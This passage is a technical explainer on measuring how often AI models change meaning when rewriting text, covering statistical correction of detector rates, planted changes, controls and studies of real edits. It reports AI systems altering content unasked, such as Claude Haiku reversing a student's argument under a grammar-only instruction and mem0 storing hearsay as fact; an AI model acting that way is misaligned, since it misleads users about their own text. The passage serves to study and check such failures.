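The controls contribute 57% of the variance and the planted changes less than 2%. If the tester made 700 more controls, the interval would narrow to about 5% to 11%, while 700 more planted changes would hardly affect it. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of test items:

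controls ÷ planted changes = (1 ÷ flagged rate − 1) × √(false-alarm rate ÷ miss rate)

For this detector, the rule gives about four controls for each planted change. But the rule is meant only for estimating the true rate, so a tester who also wants to measure recall for each of eleven types of change needs a larger share of planted changes.

Having too few controls can make a corrected rate very imprecise, as an example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had checked this kind of test on 221 infected and 32 uninfected people and found one false positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the interval ran from zero to nearly 10%.

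If several items come from the same document, resampling can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. On labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 others. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, drew new error rates at random from the range consistent with the labelled pairs, and applied the correction. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

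Correcting can make an estimate worse. If the tester had only 60 planted changes and 60 controls, with the same rates, the corrected figure would typically be off by about 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.2 for the raw 11%.

An organisation could label real rewrites instead of correcting the detector's rate. If people could label 600 random real rewrites without error, their estimate would have a margin of about 2 points, half that of the detector tested on 600 items. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on human votes between chatbot answers. For an equal number of human labels, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone. But planted changes are less work to check, and the organisation can reuse the error rates for the next batch of rewrites, as long as they still apply.

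### When the formula gives nonsense

If the detector had flagged only 30 of the 1,000 real rewrites, the estimate would be (0.03 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or −2.7%. A small negative value may be due to chance, and researchers usually report it as zero. A clearly negative value suggests that the controls were harder than the real rewrites, so the false-alarm rate measured on the controls doesn't apply to the rewrites.

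Negative corrected rates are common when an error rate is estimated from very few items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates at which models recommended products missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, a key error rate was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction formula cannot recover a positive rate when a detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, for example, a judge raised no flags on a batch of conversations in which people had confirmed 23 defects. The formula also fails if recall equals the false-alarm rate, because its denominator is then zero. Such a detector flags changed and unchanged texts equally often, so its flags carry no information.

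### Why the test set's own proportions must not enter

Half the texts in the test contain a change, compared with perhaps 8% of the real texts. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows for this difference because it uses only recall and the false-alarm rate from the test. Lee and colleagues show that other corrections do not allow for it.

One correction, the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, subtracts the flagged rate from the true rate on the labelled items and adds the difference to the rate flagged in real use. In the test, 50% of the texts had changed and the detector flagged 42.5%. Adding the 7.5-point difference to the 11% flagged in real use gives 18.5%, more than twice the right answer. Another correction applies the test's shares of changed texts among the flagged (94.1%) and the unflagged (17.4%) to real use, which gives 0.11 × 0.941 + 0.89 × 0.174, or 26%. Both methods need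 labelled items that are a random sample of the real rewrites, which planted changes are not.

Precision measured on one dataset also may not hold on another with a different prevalence, the share of items that are genuine. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets where 82% and 100% of the items were genuine. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%. Calculating precision for that dataset from recall, the false-alarm rate and prevalence gave 17.7%.

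### Weighting by type of change

Recall measured on one mix of changes needs adjusting before it applies to another. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) warns that even a measure unaffected by the proportion of positive cases may not transfer to a new set, because the cases themselves may differ.

Take a detector with a recall of 0.95 for negations and 0.55 for dropped or added qualifiers. If the tester plants equal numbers, its overall recall is 0.75. If nine in ten real changes involve qualifiers, its recall in use is:

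0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.59

With a flagged rate of 11% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated true rate is 8.6% if recall is 0.75 and 11.1% if recall is 0.59. Reweighting does not require new planted changes, but it makes the result less certain. For 150 changes of each type, the margin of error on recall rises from about 4 points with equal weights to about 7 points after reweighting, because most of the weight then falls on half the items.

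The weights have to come from real rewrites, but the flagged ones don't show accurately how common each type of change is, because the detector catches some types more often than others. If negations and qualifiers were equally common, only 37% of the caught changes would involve qualifiers (0.55 ÷ 1.50). Dividing the number of confirmed changes of each type by that type's recall corrects for this, as long as the recall isn't close to zero.

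The mix of controls needs the same care, and it matters more at low prevalence. Suppose that of the 15 false alarms in the main example, 5 were among 230 lightly edited controls (2.2%) and 10 were among 70 heavy paraphrases (14.3%). If half of the real rewrites are heavily reworded, the false-alarm rate in use is about 8.2%, and the estimated true rate falls from 8% to about 4%.

Weighting cannot correct the estimate if real changes are harder to catch than planted ones of the same type. If recall on real changes were 0.50 instead of 0.80, the same 110 flags would mean that about 13% of the rewrites had changed the meaning.

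### Comparing assistants with shared error rates

An organisation may want to know which of two assistants changes the meaning more often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the comparison can be badly wrong if the organisation measures the detector's error rates once and uses them for both assistants.

Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge built on Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

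This happened because the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's *J*, which for a detector of meaning change is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The judge's *J* was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by *J*, so the smaller *J* is, the more any mistake in the error rates distorts the corrected rate.

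Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, which used human labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

A detector of meaning change could easily have different error rates for different assistants, for instance because one assistant rewords more heavily. Suppose assistants A and B both change the meaning in 8% of rewrites, and recall is 0.80 for both, but the false-alarm rate is 5% on A's rewrites and 8% on B's. The detector will flag 11% of A's rewrites and 13.8% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 8% and 11.7%, which widens the gap from 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

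The remedy is to prepare controls and planted changes from each assistant's own rewrites and report *J* for each assistant, with an interval. Similar values of *J* give some reassurance, but a shared correction can still mislead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, Fiedler found no clear difference in *J*, yet the shared correction put Gemma between 3 and 16 points behind.

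### Adding errors on purpose

An organisation may care less about the exact rate than about a conclusion, such as "assistant B changes the meaning more often than assistant A". It can then add more errors to the detector's output and check whether the conclusion still holds.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) studied 638 conversations between people and chatbots. They used model judges to divide each conversation into goals and requirements and decide who had contributed what. One of the researchers checked samples of this work by hand and found it 92% to 97% accurate. The researchers then inserted the seven kinds of error they had seen, such as crediting the wrong speaker, into the judges' output at random. They did this at rates of up to 30%, with 300 trials at each rate.

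Three of the four main findings held in every trial, including the finding that people did most of the goal-setting. The fourth was that people increasingly added requirements under the chatbot's influence as a conversation went on. It held in 98% of trials with a 10% error rate and 86% of trials with a 30% error rate.

The errors in this simulation were random and independent, and such errors tend to shrink a difference rather than create one. Suppose the detector flags 110 of 1,000 rewrites by A and 150 of 1,000 by B. If a simulation reverses 10% of the verdicts at random, the average gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.2, and B still has more flags in about 99% of trials. With 30% reversed, B has more flags in about 78% of trials.

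A much smaller error can overturn the conclusion if it affects only one assistant. If 8% of A's rewrites changed the meaning and the false-alarm rate on B's rewrites were 9.3% instead of 5%, B's true rate would also be 8%. A tester should run a second simulation that adds false alarms to only one assistant's rewrites, and report how many are needed to remove the difference. The tester can then use controls made from B's rewrites to check whether a false-alarm rate that high is plausible.

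## Checking whether the rates hold for real edits

The corrected estimate that 8% of the organisation's rewrites changed the meaning relies on a recall of 0.80, which the tester measured on planted changes. It therefore assumes that the changes assistants make unasked are about as easy to detect as the planted ones. Using the false-alarm rate likewise assumes that everyday faithful rewrites are about as hard to recognise as the controls. The only way to test either assumption is to look at real rewrites.

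### For and against single planted changes

If a tester plants one change at a time, any difference in the detector's verdicts on a matched pair must come from that edit or from noise in the detector. Other people can repeat the test on the same items. Testers can also make an almost unlimited number of planted edits, whereas finding real changes takes a lot of reading.

If real rewrites often contain several changes in meaning, a test with one planted edit per text will underestimate a detector's recall, because the detector has more chances to catch a change in a real rewrite. The planted edits may also have the wrong mix of types. Reweighting can correct the proportions of the types tested, but it can't add a type that nobody thought of. And edits by one program or model may have a recognisable style that makes them easier to detect than real changes, especially for a detector trained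 on similar edits.

### Sparse, severe errors

Laban and colleagues simulated long editing jobs that show what some real changes look like. Each of 19 models made ten edits and undid each one, for 20 interactions per model, and a parser scored how much of the original content survived. By the end, the three best models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%.

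| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a drop of at least 10 points in the first 2 interactions | Runs with such a drop by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

Laban and colleagues found that the models restored documents almost perfectly in some rounds and typically lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few others, although the averages suggest slow erosion. Drops of at least 10 points account for about 80% of lost content. In the earlier recipe example, each of the ten ingredients is worth 4 points and each of the eight steps 5, so a 10-point drop means losing about three ingredients or two steps. A detector that often misses one dropped qualifier might still easily catch a loss of that size, so a test of only one-word changes could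 underestimate recall on these failures. Small changes may still be more common, since the 80% is a share of lost content, not of changed documents.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, so a test set consisting mainly of omissions would suit the weaker models better. For GPT 5.2, edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging files, were harder than local ones. GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents, ending at 91 on those of 1,000 tokens and 60 on those of 10,000.

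These jobs were much more demanding than a request to tidy a paragraph, so the rates of damage don't apply to ordinary rewriting. The rates are also likely to go out of date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o ended at 14.7, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, ended at 71.5. Nobody seems to have published results on this test for newer models, which may make fewer errors or different ones.

### Shifts spread through a whole text

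*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied a more familiar kind of editing, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting only the grammar to expanding the essay.

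In embedding space, the assistants' revisions moved further from the drafts than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the assistants were asked for minimal edits. With that instruction, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

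In one example, Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar. The student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Haiku changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence reverses the student's reason, removes the hedge and adds a condition. A detector with an independent 60% chance of catching each change would have a 94% chance of flagging the sentence (1 − 0.4³).

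The study doesn't show how many essays changed in meaning. Embeddings and word counts also change with harmless rewording, as the tests of similarity scores showed. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count. Some of the experts' comments concerned claims and evidence, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only the grammar. But the comments can't explain all the changes, because the models added even more emotional language without them.

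A single planted edit imitates a shift like this poorly. A tester could instead make a slight change in every paragraph, such as turning each "I doubt that" into "some question whether", and record all of them as one planted change. The matching control would need the same number of harmless edits in the same places. A detector that compares one sentence at a time may flag none of the edits, while one that reads the whole text may detect that the writer's opinion is gone.

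### A ranking that reversed

The clearest warning about invented examples comes from Kwon's tests of FACTWASH, the tool that uses word lists to check stored notes against their sources. Kwon compared it with model judges on 46 items written to defeat the lists and on 44 real notes from an AI system. The counts below follow from the precision and recall Kwon reports.

| Items | Detector | Bad notes caught | Sound notes flagged |
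|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Word lists | 15 of 26 (0.58) | 0 of 20 |
| Written | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 26 (0.92) | 0 of 20 |
| Real | Word lists | 19 of 20 (0.95) | 7 of 24 |
| Real | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 20 (0.30) | 0 of 24 |
| Real | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 1 of 24 |

Anyone choosing a detector from the written items would have picked the small judge, which then missed 14 of the 20 bad notes in the real set. The written items used unusual phrasing that a judge could interpret but the word lists did not contain. In the real notes, the judge tended to catch the loss of a conspicuous hedge, such as "rumor has it", and to pass notes that sounded plausible. The word lists' false-alarm rate also differed, from zero on the written items to 29% on the real ones.

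The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. On the real notes, the 95% interval for recall is 0.76 to 0.99 for the word lists and 0.15 to 0.52 for the small judge. A more serious concern is that Kwon reports the same precision and recall for a larger set of 109 notes used to set one of the tool's thresholds. The 44 notes probably came from that set, so 0.95 may be too high.

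The labels are uncertain too. Kwon was again the only labeller and apparently did not label these notes blind. Kwon's self-agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.47) on a separate set of email notes, and there is no such figure for the 44 notes. If some of the 20 notes labelled bad were sound, the judge was right to pass them. Even so, its recall fell from 0.92 to 0.30, and tuning the word lists could not have caused that.

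When Kwon let the language model add flags as well as withdraw them, recall on the written items rose to 93%. On real notes, however, recall did not change, and all three flags the model added were wrong.

### Differences between kinds of document

A detector's rates can also change when the same kind of AI system works on different material. Kwon found that 11 of 20 bad notes on conversations had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim. Only 2 of 29 bad notes on business emails had lost one of these, and the other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. One email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the note recorded that "Lynn works with Steve in logistics".

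The conversations were constructed to contain hearsay, so 11 of 20 is probably higher than the rate in ordinary conversation. The difference still matters when planting edits. A test set full of removed hedges might suit an organisation that summarises phone calls, but it would show little about how well a detector works on these emails. The word lists' precision on the emails was only 0.34, mainly because the changes they are meant to detect were rare there.

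Kwon also ran the word lists on 4,800 machine-written sentences from news summaries that other researchers had labelled. The lists flagged 37.5% of the sentences that all three annotators had considered free of errors. The figure was 65% before Kwon fixed two faults that Kwon's own test sets had not revealed. A "not" in a neighbouring sentence could trigger a flag, and the list for the rewritten text had "says" but not "say", so it treated "german media say" as having no attribution.

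Some of the remaining flags may be correct rather than false alarms. The annotators were looking for factual errors, and a summary that drops "according to the AP" may have none, but losing an attribution can count as a meaning change under the definition used here. Before using labels from another task to measure false alarms, a tester needs to check whether they fit the definition of meaning change being tested.

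### Training on synthetic errors

Goyal and Durrett found a similar gap in summarisation several years earlier. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, they trained detectors on two kinds of artificial error. One kind came from FactCC's rules for swapping names, numbers and pronouns, and the other came from a paraphrasing model's tenth-best outputs, which are more likely than its best ones to contain mistakes. The detectors were consistently more than 90% accurate on new examples of the same artificial errors.

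On real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the detectors' balanced accuracy was between 64% and 77%. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, it was between 51% and 54%, barely better than guessing. Scores on artificial errors were also a poor guide to which version of a detector to use, because as training continued, accuracy on artificial errors stayed constant while accuracy on real ones went up and down.

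The real errors differed from the planted ones. About 60% of the errors in the BBC summaries added information that was not in the article. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary placed two boys "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands" when they were in hospital after a trip there, a kind of error that swapping one name for another doesn't produce.

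Two other factors probably explain part of the gap. These detectors were trained on artificial errors, so they could learn patterns specific to the program that generated those errors. A text diff or a model judge that has never seen such examples may lose less accuracy on real changes. The controls were also poor, because the training data treated the human-written BBC summaries as accurate when earlier research had found unsupported content in about 75% of them.

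Training on real examples helped, but only on the same kind of document. After training on 2,000 labelled BBC summaries, the best detector reached 78.7% on other BBC summaries, while the best result on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 55.9%. A test set copied from real changes in one kind of document may therefore be no better than an invented one for testing detectors on another kind.

### Rankings and the debate over mutants

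Planted changes can rank detectors in the right order even if the rates are wrong, which may be enough for someone who only wants to choose the best one. Eigler and colleagues used artificially damaged texts to rank metrics. For answers to questions, their rankings were often close to those from human ratings, but the results for news summaries were mixed. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.27 to 0.51 for translations from English into Czech and Icelandic. It reached about 0.95 for translations from Czech into Ukrainian, partly because a version of ROUGE discarded Cyrillic letters and was therefore easy to rank as a bad metric.

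Detection rates on planted edits can correlate perfectly with rates on real ones and still be too high. If three detectors caught 90%, 80% and 70% of planted changes but 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, the rankings would match, but each planted-edit rate would overstate the real one by 40 percentage points. Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that a new task may need a small set of human labels to check the method.

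Software engineers have debated a similar question about mutants, copies of a program that each contain one small planted fault. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. People who plant changes of meaning may also make them too subtle, especially if they are trying to defeat a detector, as Kwon was. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024) reports that, in experiments with 357 real faults from five open-source programs, detection of mutants correlated with detection of real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests covered.

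*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), however, cites a study that concluded mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults. The paper also suggests that mutants could be spread more evenly through a program than real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the usual mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logical faults and too few faults in algorithms. Planted changes could have the same problems if a tester chooses sentences at random or plants mostly altered numbers and negations.

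*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that mutants are useful when they are "coupled" to real faults, meaning that a test that detects the mutant may also detect the real fault. A planted change meets this standard if detectors catch it when they catch real changes and miss it when they miss real ones, even if it doesn't look real. Kwon's written items did not meet this standard, because the judge that caught most of them missed most of the real bad notes.

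### Labelling a sample of real rewrites

The most direct check is to have readers label real rewrites, both flagged and unflagged. Suppose the organisation's readers check all 110 flagged rewrites and a random 200 of the other 890:

| | Rewrites | Checked | Changed in the sample | Estimated total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 110 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 890 | 200 | 9 | 40 |

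Recall on real changes is then about 60 out of 100, or 0.60, and about 10% of the rewrites changed the meaning. The organisation had expected 64 changed rewrites among the flagged ones and 16 among the rest, based on the error rates from planted changes. If the readers had checked only the flagged rewrites, they would have missed the problem, because 60 is close to 64. The large difference is in the unflagged rewrites, where about 40 had changed the meaning instead of the expected 16.

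The estimate of 40 missed changes is rough. Finding 9 missed changes in a sample of 200 unflagged rewrites is consistent with about 21 to 74 among all 890, which puts recall between about 0.45 and 0.74. This whole range is below the interval of 0.75 to 0.84 for planted changes. A much smaller sample would be of little use. If readers checked 50 unflagged rewrites and found no changes, there could still be about 60 missed changes among the 890, and recall could be as low as 0.5.

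As with controls, readers should not know which rewrites the detector flagged. Kwon's blind sample of email notes contained 150 of the 406 flagged notes and 150 of the 1,009 unflagged ones. Each unflagged note in the sample represents 6.7 notes and each flagged one 2.7, so the calculation has to weight them accordingly. Kwon had labelled 101 of the 300 notes by the time of the analysis.

The readers also need to judge what the detector is meant to judge. Kwon judged whether each email note would mislead a later reader, which covers invented claims as well as lost hedges. Kwon later withdrew an overall recall figure because it mostly reflected this broader question. If readers record the type of each change, the tester can calculate recall on only the types the detector is supposed to catch.

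### Copying real changes

The tester can also use the labelled sample to decide which edits to plant. In the example, the readers found 69 changed rewrites. For each one, the tester can note how many changes it contains and the type, size and place of each change. The 9 changed rewrites from the unflagged group should each count about 4.5 times, because readers checked only 200 of the 890 rewrites in that group. Without this weighting, the new test set would contain too many of the changes that the detector already catches.

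An editor can also turn a real change into a matched pair by correcting it and leaving the rest of the rewrite alone. The corrected version is the control if readers certify it as faithful. When a rewrite has several changes, the editor can make extra copies that each keep just one, to test whether the detector catches each change alone or needs several together. If a detector's recall is 0.80 on planted removals of hedges and 0.60 on real ones of similar size, the planted ones are probably too easy.

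If real changes are rare, a tester can provoke them. Kwon wrote ten short sources containing hedged hearsay and five containing confident statements, and gave them to mem0, a widely available program that stores notes for AI assistants. One source began, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access". mem0 stored a note that Alice had been promoted to admin, with a rough date that the source had not given. The tester chooses the sources, but the system makes the changes itself. This method can't measure how common such changes are, and results may vary between runs. In one run, mem0 stored nothing from a source that it seriously distorted in another.

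### Unfamiliar types and later changes

No sample will contain every type of change, so a tester also needs some idea of how the detector will do on types nobody has seen. One way to estimate this is to leave a type out when writing the judge's instructions or training the detector, then measure recall on it. That type may happen to be easy, so it is better to do this for each type in turn. If recall averages 80% on types that were included in development and 55% on the same types when they were left out, 55% is the better guide to recall on unfamiliar changes.

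If the organisation changes the detector's model or prompt, it can rerun the detector on the existing planted changes, controls and labelled rewrites without any new labelling. If it changes the assistant or the rewriting instructions, it needs a fresh sample of real rewrites, because the new set-up may make different changes. With a stronger assistant, for example, missing passages may become rarer and wrong details may make up more of the damage, as in the tests by Laban and colleagues. A detector that is better at finding missing passages than wrong details could then raise fewer flags while its recall falls.
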